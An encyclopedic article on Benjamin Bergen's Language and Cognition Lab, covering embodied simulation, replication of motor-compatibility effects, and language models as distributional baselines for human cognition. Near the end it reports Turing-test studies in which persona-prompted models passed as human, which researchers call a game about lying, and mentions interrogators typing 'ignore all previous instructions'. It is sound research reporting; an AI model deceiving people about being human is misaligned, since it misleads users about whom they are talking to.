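# Benjamin Bergen's Language and Cognition Lab and the language model researchers it trained

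## Bergen's lab and the theory that meaning is bodily simulation

Benjamin Bergen is a cognitive scientist who directs the Language and Cognition Lab at the University of California, San Diego. The lab became known for research on the body's role in understanding language, including whether a person who reads about throwing a ball uses the same brain systems that control throwing. Around 2020, its students began working with language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They first used the models to find out how much people could learn from language alone, and later studied them for their own sake. Several of these students, including Cameron Jones, Tyler Chang, James Michaelov and Sean Trott, have since continued that work at other universities and AI organisations.

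Bergen studied at Berkeley as an undergraduate and graduate student, he told The UCSD Guardian, a campus newspaper. He then spent eight years at the University of Hawaii before moving to San Diego in 2009. His 2001 doctoral thesis, listed on his website, was about the sound patterns of language. His adviser was George Lakoff, a linguist known for arguing that people think about abstract things in terms of physical ones, so that they speak of "doling out" justice as though it were a substance. Bergen's interests since then have ranged from talking while driving to swearing, the subject of his second book.

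Bergen's first book, *Louder Than Words* (2012), is about what happens in a person's head when a word means something to them. One established answer was that the mind translates words into abstract symbols, a "language of thought" that philosophers nickname Mentalese. From the 1970s, some linguists, philosophers and psychologists began to suspect that meaning had more to do with bodily experience, a view they called embodiment. In *Embodied Cognition*, an excerpt from the book, Bergen (2012) concedes that for a long time this view lacked a mechanism. In the mid-1990s, three groups arrived at one at about the same time: Larry Barsalou and his students at Emory University, a group of neuroscientists in Parma, and researchers at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, where Bergen was then working as a graduate student.

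They proposed the embodied simulation hypothesis, which holds that people understand language partly by re-enacting in the brain the sights, sounds and actions it describes. On this account, when someone reads about a polar bear that creeps along on its belly and then pounces on its prey, the visual system builds something like the sight of the bear, the auditory system may supply the scrape of fur on ice, and the motor system may rehearse the pounce. Most of this happens without awareness, and Bergen considers the mental images people do notice only a small part of it.

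It follows that meaning should differ from person to person, since people have lived different lives. Bergen's favourite illustration is the phrase "flying pigs". Most people he asked informally imagined a pig with bird's wings at its shoulders. A minority imagined a pig in a cape, with its front legs stretched out like Superman's arms. Nobody had seen either, so each person must have put the animal together from things they had seen.

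Bergen was more guarded when he wrote for specialists. *Embodiment, simulation and meaning*, his 2015 handbook chapter, traces the idea back to the neurologist Carl Wernicke, who wrote in 1874 that the concept of a bell consists of memories of how bells look, feel and sound. The chapter also lists what simulation handles badly. A "safe beach" may be one where swimmers are in no danger or one that is in no danger of washing away, and no single image of safety covers both. Words like "justice" and "truth" are harder still. Bergen wrote that none of the main versions of the theory treats simulation as necessary or sufficient for all meaning, and that it was an open question what simulation does, if anything.

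### The action-sentence compatibility effect

Nobody can observe a simulation directly, so experimenters look for its side effects. If understanding a sentence about an action uses the motor system, the sentence should make a similar movement easier just afterwards. Glenberg and Kaschak (2002) tested this in *Grounding language in action*. Participants held down a middle button while they read a sentence, decided whether it made sense, then let go and reached for one of two other buttons, one nearer the body and one farther away. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement toward the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes one away. The researchers predicted that participants would let go of the middle button sooner when the direction of the sentence matched the direction of the reach. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because the speed depends on whether the two directions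 match, and neither direction has to be faster in itself.

In the first experiment, with 35 people, the interaction was about 155 milliseconds, just under 9% of the average response time of roughly 1,766 milliseconds. That is a large effect for this sort of research, and it became standard evidence for embodiment. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper by researchers in the field, counted more than 2,700 citations of the original article by April 2022.

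Bergen had found the effect himself in Hawaii in 2005. In *Sentence Understanding Engages Motor Processes*, Bergen and Wheeler tested 54 students on sentences that did not involve the reader, such as "John is opening the drawer". The time students took to let go of the middle button, where Glenberg and Kaschak had seen their effect, showed no interaction, but the time they then took to reach the second button did. A second experiment compared hand shapes instead of directions (gripping a microphone against patting a cushion, with a fist or an open palm for the response), and again the effect appeared only in the later measure. Bergen and Wheeler took this as support for simulation. The support was weaker than it looked, because an effect that may count on either of two measures has two chances to appear by luck, although its appearance on the same measure in both experiments is some reassurance.

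In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could find an effect close to the original 155 milliseconds. The team also included Glenberg, Bergen, Joshua Davis and Sean Trott. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They also decided in advance that an interaction above 100 milliseconds would agree with the earlier literature, and that one below 50 would be too small to be of interest.

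Eighteen laboratories recruited 1,492 people and kept 1,278 after excluding left-handers, people who made too many errors and non-native speakers whose English was too weak. Participants heard the sentences through headphones while a coloured square on the screen showed which button to press if the sentence made sense. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the pooled estimate was close to zero.

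In the twelve English-speaking laboratories, after sentences about movement toward the body, people let go of the button at an average of 1,928 milliseconds when they had to reach toward themselves and 1,929 when they had to reach away. After sentences about movement away, the figures were 1,941 and 1,942. The overall average was therefore 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the reach matched the sentence. The margin of error was about half a percent in either direction, so the data ruled out an effect of the size the team had called interesting. The interaction didn't show up in the time of the reach either, where Bergen and Wheeler had found it. The six laboratories with non-native speakers got the same result from poorer data, having thrown out a median of 16 of the 40 test sentences because of errors.

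The replication used a 2006 version of the task, not the exact procedure of 2002, and Morey and colleagues admit that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. There is still a small chance that the effect occurs under other conditions. Winter, Dudschig and colleagues (2022), in *The action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, pooled the published studies and found a small effect whose direction seemed to depend on the delay between sentence and movement. They also found signs of publication bias. A small average effect in a literature with such signs is poor evidence against a large preregistered null result. Winter and Kaschak have since contributed to a wider meta-analysis of related effects, *Meta-Analysis of Motor Compatibility Effects in Embodied Language Research* (Winter, Kaup and colleagues), and the abstract still describes the reliability of these effects as in question.

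Morey and colleagues thought their result cast doubt on behavioural experiments with much the same design. It has no clear bearing on brain scans, which show raised activity in motor areas when people read about actions, or on quite different kinds of behavioural study. Bergen's chapter describes one in which people listened to stories while looking at a blank screen, believing that the eye-tracker was off. Their eyes still tended to move in the direction of the motion in the story.

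Six years before the replication, Bergen had pointed out that activity in the motor system could be a by-product of understanding. A reader might work out the meaning with abstract symbols, and activation might then spread to connected motor areas without helping comprehension. Brain scans and priming experiments cannot exclude this, and the compatibility effect could not have excluded it even if it had replicated. Studies could exclude it by testing comprehension when brain damage, fatigue, or magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt a patch of cortex interfere with the motor system. Magnetic pulses over motor regions made it harder for people to produce verbs but not nouns. In another study, people who had just moved 600 beans by hand in one direction were slower to judge sentences about motion in that direction. However, the bean experiment used the same kind of toward-and-away sentences as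 the effect that failed to replicate, and it needs a large replication before it can count as strong evidence.

The lab continued to study the subject. Bergen's publication list includes a 2025 paper, co-written by Trott, on whether people reading in a second language remember the shapes that sentences imply. According to the same list, the lab's first papers using language models date from 2020, before the replication came out.

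### Meaning from words alone

The main alternative to simulation in the lab's later work is the distributional hypothesis, the view that a word's meaning can be learned from the contexts in which it occurs. Linguists usually trace it to Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. By the late 1990s psychologists had implemented it in software. A program records which words appear near each other in a large body of text, then gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that summarises which words appear near it. "Doctor" and "nurse" appear near similar words, so they get similar vectors, and the program can rate them as close in meaning without any information about hospitals.

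The standard objection is that such a system has no connection to the world. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and compared it to learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads to other entries. According to Bergen's chapter, either some basic symbols are innate or symbols must at some point connect with something other than symbols. Simulation offers such a connection because it makes concepts out of the same stuff as perception and action. Bergen also thought that the distributional programs of the time failed to account for human behaviour. He relied on earlier work by Glenberg and a colleague that tested unusual but workable uses of objects, and the lab later repeated this test with newer models.

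Two claims tend to get confused here. The first is that a symbol with no tie to the world means nothing, however skillfully a machine manipulates it. This is a claim about what meaning is, so no test score could refute it. The second is that text leaves out some of what people know from having bodies, because they never write it down or don't write it often enough for a program to learn it. A defender of the distributional view can answer that writers have bodies too, and that their text is full of traces of them. For example, "towel" and "dry" appear together because people dry themselves with towels. Researchers can measure how much bodily knowledge such traces carry.

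Bergen had worked with computers on both sides of this divide for years. On the bodily side, he and Nancy Chang developed a formal notation called Embodied Construction Grammar. *Embodied Construction Grammar in Simulation-Based Language Understanding* presents it as a way for a program to analyse a sentence and pass the result to a simulation. Its units, called constructions, each pair a form with a meaning. The entry for "cat" links the spelling to a subtype of animal. In *Embodied Construction Grammar*, Bergen and Chang meant this category as a pointer to everything a person has seen, heard and felt of cats, rather than as an ordinary dictionary label. The pointer for "jump" leads to a motor routine whose stages are coiling the legs, extending them fast and leaving the ground. The verb starts the routine, and the rest of the sentence specifies who jumps and where.

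The design was ambitious, but it was not used outside research labs. *Language (Re)modelling* (2020), a position paper that itself argues for embodied language software, says such grammars have intellectual merit but that nobody had built them in a way that scaled readily to mainstream use.

In *Finding Non-Arbitrary Form-Meaning Systematicity Using String-Metric Learning for Kernel Regression* (2016), Gutiérrez, Levy and Bergen asked whether the spelling of an English word gives any hint of its meaning. Linguists generally assume that it does not, but there are clusters of exceptions. At least 38 English words related to vision start with "gl", including "glow", "glint" and "gleam". The researchers took 4,949 words that have no smaller meaningful parts and gave each a vector of 100 numbers learned from text. They then estimated each word's vector from the vectors of similarly spelled words,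 while an algorithm learned which letter changes mattered most. When they randomly shuffled the meanings among the words 1,000 times, the estimates were never as good as with the real vocabulary, which suggests that the link is real. It is also tiny. The predicted distances in meaning had a correlation of about 0.10 with the true ones, which amounts to around 1% of the variation. *Meaning to Form* (2019), which covers 106 languages, also reports a real but quite small link. For the lab's history, the use of these vectors is as interesting as the finding, because Bergen was representing what words mean with information learned only from text.

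### Language models and surprisal

A language model takes the distributional idea further. It is a program trained on text to assign probabilities to the next word or word-part. Its parameters, the numbers inside its network, start out random. During training, the program receives a stretch of text and gives every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the item that did come next more probable. After many repetitions, the predictions become good. They also depend on the whole preceding passage, whereas the older programs gave a word like "bank" one vector to cover both rivers and money.

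From these probabilities researchers compute surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding context)

If a model gives "pen" a probability of 1/8 after "Art handed you the", the surprisal of "pen" is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. If "volcano" gets 1/1,024, its surprisal is 10 bits. A word that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Because surprisal is logarithmic, the surprisals of successive words can be added. Two successive words with a probability of 1/8 each have a joint probability of 1/64 and a total surprisal of 3 + 3 = 6 bits.

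A text-only model is useful to someone with Bergen's interests because it has never held a pen or handed one to anybody, so whatever it gets right about pens came from text. In the talk abstract *Large Language Models are impressive but we still need grounding to explain human cognition*, Bergen describes giving people and models the same task and measuring how much of the variation in people's responses the models can explain. Any variation they can't explain might be due to grounding, or at least to something beyond the statistics of words.

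## Language models as a measure of what language alone can teach, 2020–2023

Bergen's students turned this comparison into a standard procedure, which they call the distributional baseline. They had used it for several years before Trott, Michaelov, Jones, Chang and Bergen (2026) explained it to other psychologists in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*.

The procedure deals with a common problem in experiments that use sentences. Suppose people find "He used his shirt to dry his feet" more sensible than "He used his glasses to dry his feet". This could be because of what they know from handling shirts and glasses. It could also be because the first sentence is more probable, given everything they have read and heard, and people respond differently to probable words. Psychologists already control for how common a word is, for much the same reason.

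Researchers start with passages that differ only in the thing they want to study, here whether the object would do the job. They give the same passages to people and to a model, and record the people's answers and the model's surprisal. Then they check whether the surprisal differs between the two versions. If it does, they use regression, a method for predicting one quantity from others, to compare two formulas:

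answer = a + b × surprisal

answer = a + b × surprisal + c × condition

The condition is 1 for the shirt and 0 for the glasses, and software picks a, b and c so that each formula fits people's answers as closely as possible. If the second formula fits better by more than chance would explain, the manipulation affects people in some way that the model's probabilities don't capture. If not, the probabilities account for the whole effect.

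If even one model fully accounts for human responses, then some learner can get the necessary information from text. This doesn't show that people learn it that way, since they could learn about towels, for example, by using them. A model's failure proves less, because another model might succeed. Trott and colleagues consider failure by the best available model strong evidence that language is not enough, and stronger still if a range of models fail. That is reasonable, but the evidence is limited to existing models.

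Surprisal reflects odd phrasing and rare words as well as whatever the researchers are studying, so expecting it to account fully for an effect may be too much. Trott and colleagues answer that such quirks matter only if they differ systematically between conditions, but this isn't quite right, because random errors can matter too. Suppose height alone decides who can reach a shelf, and a researcher measures height with an inaccurate tape measure. Men are taller on average, so being male will still seem to help, even after the researcher controls for measured height. Similarly, if surprisal is a noisy measure of predictability, the manipulation can seem to have a separate effect that predictability really caused. When a model accounts for only part of an effect, the rest may still come from language.

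### Affordances

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible for a particular agent. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. In 2000 Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 scenarios about unusual uses of objects. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs something to dry his feet with. Depending on the version, he uses his shirt, his glasses or his towel. Glenberg and Robertson chose the objects so that latent semantic analysis, a word-vector program of the time, rated the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People still found the shirt far more sensible than the glasses.

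Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the same scenarios to three newer models. BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a missing word from the text on both sides of it, showed no reliable difference between the workable and unworkable objects. OpenAI's GPT-3, which predicts from the preceding text alone, was about 500 times larger. Its surprisal was higher for the glasses than for the shirt, but it showed no reliable difference between the shirt and the towel, although the towel is the obvious choice.

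The researchers recruited 142 students and kept 123. Most of those excluded had failed attention checks or taken more than an hour. Each student rated one version of every scenario from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). They rated towels as more sensible than shirts, and shirts as more sensible than glasses. For the comparison between shirts and glasses, GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in the ratings, and the manipulation explained 34%. Adding the manipulation improved the fit for every model the researchers used.

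Jones and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 accounted for about a third of the human effect. This estimate is rough because some of the 13% may come from differences between scenarios that are unrelated to whether the object would work. It is also based on only 18 scenarios, which Glenberg and Robertson had picked because an earlier program failed on them.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. GPT-3 had just made a distinction that the older program could not, so one could equally expect a larger model to close the rest of the gap. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this reading. They also acknowledge that if something is missing, it could be innate concepts or an ability to reason in steps, rather than a body. The best evidence that perception is what is missing comes from a 2012 study by Johns and Jones (a different Jones). When they added people's descriptions of how objects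 look and feel to word vectors, the vectors put the towel, the shirt and the glasses in the same order as people did.

Training models on pictures as well as text is one possible way to supply the missing experience. Trott and colleagues report that in comparisons so far, including some by Jones and Trott, this has not always brought the models' predictions closer to human behaviour.

Jones and Bergen applied the baseline to another kind of physical knowledge. In "When the rock fell on the vase, it broke", most people take "it" to mean the vase. According to a reanalysis by Trott and colleagues, GPT-3's probabilities and some control variables explained 41% of the variation between sentences in how people interpreted the pronoun. With the same controls, other people's ratings of which reading was more plausible explained 87%, but those people had judged the same sentences, so their ratings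 were bound to predict human answers well. In a second experiment, participants slowed down when the next sentence contradicted the plausible reading, and GPT-3's surprisal explained almost none of this slowdown.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a 2026 model might account for more than the third of the affordance effect that GPT-3 did. But testing a current chatbot would not settle how much language alone can teach, because companies train chatbots further on human ratings and examples of good answers, and often on images. Trott and colleagues therefore recommend using base models, which have learned only to predict text, for such tests.

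### False beliefs

The next study applied the method, previously used on objects, to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists disagree about where this ability comes from. Some think it is largely innate, while others think children build it from experience, including hearing words such as "know" and "think". *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of this ability a learner could acquire from language alone. The four students and Bergen wrote the paper and revised it in 2023.

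They used the false belief task, a standard test of whether someone can tell when a character's belief is no longer true. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back, and the passage ends "Sean thinks the book is in the". The right answer is "box", since Sean did not see the move. In the matching version, he watches Anna move it, so the right answer is "basket". The team wrote 12 such stories, each in 16 versions, for a total of 192 passages. They varied which location came first, which came last, and whether the final sentence said what Sean "thinks" or only where he "goes to get" the book. The stories were new, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training.

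For each passage the researchers computed the log-odds:

log P(original location) − log P(new location)

Positive log-odds mean that the model gave the original location the higher probability. The log-odds were higher when the character had missed the move, so GPT-3's predictions depended on what the character knew. It gave the right location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. After "thinks", GPT-3 tended to give the original location the higher probability whatever the character had seen, and after "goes to get" it tended to favour the true location. Trott and colleagues suggest that it had learned that writers in English tend to mention what someone thinks when that person is wrong.

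The researchers kept answers from 613 people, who were right 82.7% of the time. What the character knew still helped to predict people's answers when the regression included GPT-3's log-odds. In the 2026 reanalysis, the log-odds and control variables explained about 33% of the variation between passages, and adding what the character knew raised this to about 66%.

The comparison with GPT-3 is open to objection because the researchers excluded nearly half of their participants. They recruited 1,156 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 513 failed at least one of two questions about where the object really was at the start and end of the story. Before any exclusions, people were right only 55.8% of the time. Excluding only those who named neither location raises the figure to 73.1%, still slightly below GPT-3's.

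Trott and colleagues reply that they had preregistered the exclusions but not the analysis without them. They add that Mechanical Turk has known problems with bots and careless workers, and that psychologists usually assume adults do almost perfectly on this task. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location in the story, which suggests that many people weren't reading. But the checks also removed anyone who tried and lost track of the object, which is one way to fail the task. The fair comparison is between GPT-3 and people who had followed the story. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly for 86% of the passages.

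Another weakness is that the researchers used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In 2026, the same five researchers advised against using this kind of model. When they let each model write the next word itself, text-davinci-002 was right 73.4% of the time and the original GPT-3 60.4%, so some of the headline score may come from the extra training. A later rerun on 41 models gives a broader picture.

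GPT-3 was also trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times what a ten-year-old has heard. Its partial success shows that text contains some of the information needed to follow other people's beliefs, but a child would have to extract that information from far less text. Trott and colleagues set out two opposing views on whether GPT-3 really attributes beliefs to anyone, and endorsed neither. One is that psychologists credit infants and apes with this ability when they pass such tests, so they should credit machines too. The other is that a machine without a body or a social life cannot have the ability, so its success shows a flaw in the test.

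### The N400

Michaelov applied the baseline to the brain's response to words. The N400 is an electrical response, recorded with electrodes on the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is less expected. Its size depends on how well the context prepared the reader for the word that came, and a strong expectation of some other word doesn't make it larger. This makes surprisal a natural match for it. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the property with two sentences. "The bill was due at the end of the hour" leads readers to expect "month" instead of "hour", while "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key" creates no such expectation of a particular word. Unlikely endings produce N400s of about the same size in both kinds of sentence.

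Surprisal works the same way. The surprisal of "hour" depends only on that word's own probability, whether the remaining probability is all on "month" or spread over a thousand words.

In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2020) ran the sentences from 11 published experiments through two recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. In most cases, the kind of sentence that had produced a larger N400 also had higher surprisal. The exceptions went in both directions. In a sentence like "Prosecutors rarely accuse defendants", the word "rarely" affected the brain's response to "defendants", but the models' surprisal did not reflect this. "The murder had been witnessing by the three bystanders" had much higher surprisal than correct sentences, without a matching rise in the N400.

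Until then, researchers had usually measured how predictable a word is by asking people. In a cloze test, participants read the start of a sentence and fill in the next word, and a word's cloze probability is the share of them who choose it. In *So Cloze yet so Far*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) compared cloze probability with the surprisal of eight language models, using recordings of 334 people from nine British laboratories. To keep the comparison fair, they dropped every word that nobody had guessed. This and some limits on vocabulary left 15,551 recordings from 94 sentences.

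Surprisal from three of the models, GPT-3, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fitted the N400 better than people's guesses did. GPT-3's AIC, a score on which lower is better and a difference of 4 is considerable, was about 11 lower than that of the guesses. Adding surprisal from any of these three models to a regression that already included the guesses improved the fit significantly, but adding the guesses to a regression that already included the surprisal did not. Surprisal from the two recurrent networks and GPT-2 fitted the N400 worse than the guesses did.

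Some of the models' advantage may come only from measuring predictability more finely than the cloze test does, so this doesn't show that GPT-3 predicts words better than people do. The cloze figures came from 30 people per sentence, so the lowest score above zero was 1 in 30, and a word that should score 1 in 100 would usually score zero. A model can assign any probability, however small. Filling in a gap is also slow and deliberate, and each person reports only a first choice.

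In the 2024 study, Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the N400 reflects anything besides prediction. Fifty people read 125 sentence openings with four possible endings, such as "It's hard to admit when one is wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". In a cloze test, nearly half of people on average gave the best ending and only about 2% gave a related one like "incorrect", yet the N400s to the two were almost the same. Some researchers explain such results with a second process that responds to similarity in meaning. But once the regression included GPT-3's surprisal, neither the similarity between the last word and the rest of the sentence nor ratings of plausibility helped explain the N400. Prediction alone could therefore be enough to explain it, and a text-only model can make those predictions.

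Surprisal does not match N400 amplitude exactly. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* (2024) reports a better fit from surprisal raised to the power of 0.6, so that doubling a word's surprisal increases the predicted response by only about half. According to *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures Only if Enriched by an Agent Preference Principle*, surprisal alone is also not enough to predict responses to sentences about who did what to whom. Even so, the N400 is the clearest case in which the lab found that the statistics of language could explain a whole effect. It also answers the complaint that the method is too demanding for a model.

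### How models and children learn words

The studies so far used finished models. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models from scratch on books and Wikipedia and tracked how they learned 611 words. The words came from a checklist that parents use to report what their children say. At about 200 points in training, Chang and Bergen measured each word's average surprisal in real sentences. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. In one model, those levels were 14.9 and 4.4 bits for the word "for", so the cutoff was about 9.65 bits. They counted a word as learned by children at the age when half of them said it.

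The first words that all the models learned included "a", "and", "the" and "was", while children's first words included "mommy", "ball", "moo" and "woof". The words the models learned last included "giraffe", "popsicle" and "quack", while those children learned last included "if", "each" and "would". How often a word appeared in the training text explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned it, whereas frequency explained 1% for children. The table shows how each property of a word was related to when it was learned, after controlling for the others.

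| Property of the word | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later, in three of the four | Later |
| More letters | Earlier | Later |
| More concrete, like "ball" | No effect | Earlier |

English-speaking children tend to learn nouns before verbs and adjectives, but the two models that processed text only from left to right learned nouns after verbs and adjectives.

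Chang and Bergen took the results for concrete words and nouns as a sign that seeing and handling things, and dealing with other people, shape which words children learn first. The models did not learn concrete words early, though they should have if the sentences those words occur in were enough to make them easy to learn.

That is good evidence against the simpler explanation, but the models and the children learned from very different language. The models were trained on 852 million words and word-parts of mostly adult prose, with sentences more than three times as long as those spoken to small children. Children hear roughly 19 million words in their first four years. The measures also differ, since a child has to say the word and a model only has to predict it. A model trained on what parents say to toddlers would be a fairer test.

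The models also went through similar stages, whatever their design. Early in training, they ignored context and gave each word a probability close to its overall frequency. Next they relied on the neighbouring words, and only later on more of the sentence. The surprisal of a rare word such as "lollipop" rose at first and then fell, because its overall frequency is lower than the equal probability that random guessing gives every word in the vocabulary.

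## Testing how language models reason about, imitate and mislead people, 2023–2026

In its early work, the lab used language models to stand in for everything a person could learn from text, so the models' successes and failures were mainly evidence about people. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people began talking to language models, and it became important to know what the models could do and how they might affect their users. The lab now used its old methods, such as matched passages and human comparison groups, to test whether a model could work out what people think, pass for a person or lie to one.

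### Six tests of theory of mind

The lab's 2023 false belief study tested one narrow skill, which a model could have without the rest of theory of mind. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) put together a broader test, EPITOME, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*. EPITOME has six experiments, four adapted from other researchers' work.

| Task | What the reader has to work out |
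|---|---|
| False belief | Where a character thinks an object is after someone has moved it |
| Recursive mindreading | What one character thinks another knows about a third, and so on, up to seven levels deep |
| Short story | What the characters in a Hemingway story feel and intend |
| Strange stories | Why someone says something untrue, such as a white lie or a joke |
| Indirect requests | Whether a remark about the cold is a request to turn on the heater |
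| Scalar implicature | Whether "some" implies "not all" |

The last two depend on what the speaker knows. A visitor who says "It's cold in here" is probably making a request if they don't know that the heater is broken, and is only complaining if they do. Someone who has opened all three of their letters and says "some of the letters have checks inside" implies that at least one does not, but someone who has opened only two can't imply anything about the third.

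Jones, Trott and Bergen gave all six tasks to people as well as to five language models, so they could compare the models with human answers instead of assuming that people would answer perfectly. The models matched people on several tasks but made systematic errors on others, especially where a reader has to infer what a speaker means from what the speaker knows.

*Does reading words help you to read minds?* (2024), by the same three researchers, examined the recursive task more closely. GPT-3 did about as well as people on questions with up to four levels of nested mental states ("she thinks that he knows") and worse than people beyond that. It was nearly perfect on seven-level questions that weren't about minds, so the depth of nesting alone did not explain the gap.

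The researchers concluded that human-level theory of mind may require more than the statistics of language, though results from a later model could overturn this conclusion, as with affordances.

### Small changes to a familiar story

A high score on these tasks can also overstate a model's ability, because its training text may have contained many similar stories. One way to check for this is to change a detail that should change the answer.

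In the unexpected contents task, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam". She has never seen it before and is delighted when she reads the label. The model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating", and the right answer is "jam", because Anna believes the label. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-4 solved this task 90% of the time and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, then made the container transparent, so that Anna could see the ice cream and the right answer became "ice cream". GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95%. When another team tested this change on a larger set of stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right 18.8% of the time.

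Some researchers took this as proof that the models were matching familiar patterns. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, including Jones and Bergen, tried to find the exact step at which the models went wrong. They noted that a reader needs several small inferences to reach "ice cream": people can see into a transparent container, someone who reads its label will also look at it, and someone who looks at ice cream will recognise it. The researchers wrote versions of the story that stated one or more of these inferences outright. If stating an inference raised a model's score, the model had probably been missing it.

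They ran 14 stories 20 times each on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 initially answered about 20% correctly. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that Anna looked at the container after reading the label raised the score to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between the two foods. When the story also said that she "recognizes what is inside", GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

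The extra sentence also put more words between the label and the answer, which might have helped by itself. So the researchers tried a version in which Anna recognises what is written on the label, and GPT-4 scored 27%. In another version, she "visualizes" what is inside, which mentions her mind without saying that she identifies the food, and GPT-4 scored 56%. Both changes helped a little, but neither score came close to 90%.

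Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, since their versions were no more similar to the original stories than the ones it had failed. They also accept that its theory of mind was not robust, because knowing what someone will recognise when they look at it is arguably part of theory of mind. The second point seems stronger, because the successful version says that Anna recognises the ice cream, which leaves the model little to infer about her beliefs.

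The study is most useful as a warning about the tests. A false belief story tests belief reasoning together with everything else a reader needs to follow the story, so a wrong answer doesn't show which ability failed. Human performance is also an imperfect standard. Pi and colleagues cite a study in which people also did relatively badly on the transparent container, possibly because mentioning a label in the story suggests that the label matters.

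In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observe that the growing number of theory of mind tests has not led researchers to agree. They blame this partly on confusion over whether a model should match people's behaviour or the mental processes behind it.

### The Turing tests

The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, assesses only behaviour. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025, Jones and Bergen used a two-party version, in which each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. They judged real people to be human 67% of the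 time, so they could still tell GPT-4 from people to some extent.

In Turing's own three-party version, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person, so the interrogator cannot call both human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They first released the results as a preprint in 2025.

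Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others received a shorter prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and gave them background information such as recent news. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%.

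| Machine | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat real people in both groups by more than chance would explain. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its 45% among students comes from 108 games, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, so students may have been somewhat able to spot it.

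The typical five-minute game had only eight messages, so the researchers ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, Llama 56% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time.

A machine can seem more human than a human because interrogators compare both with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Most interrogators relied on small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few did. Jones and Bergen say the human participants might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

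In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the Turing test that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". He thinks the models can act human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do it. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says people should be less confident that strangers online are human.

The main objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence is that people are poor judges of it. ELIZA has almost no intelligence, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude. The persona results strengthen the objection, because the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it better at reasoning. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't be enough, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This doesn't follow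 if interrogators judge mainly by style, which was the reason they gave most often.

### Deception without instructions

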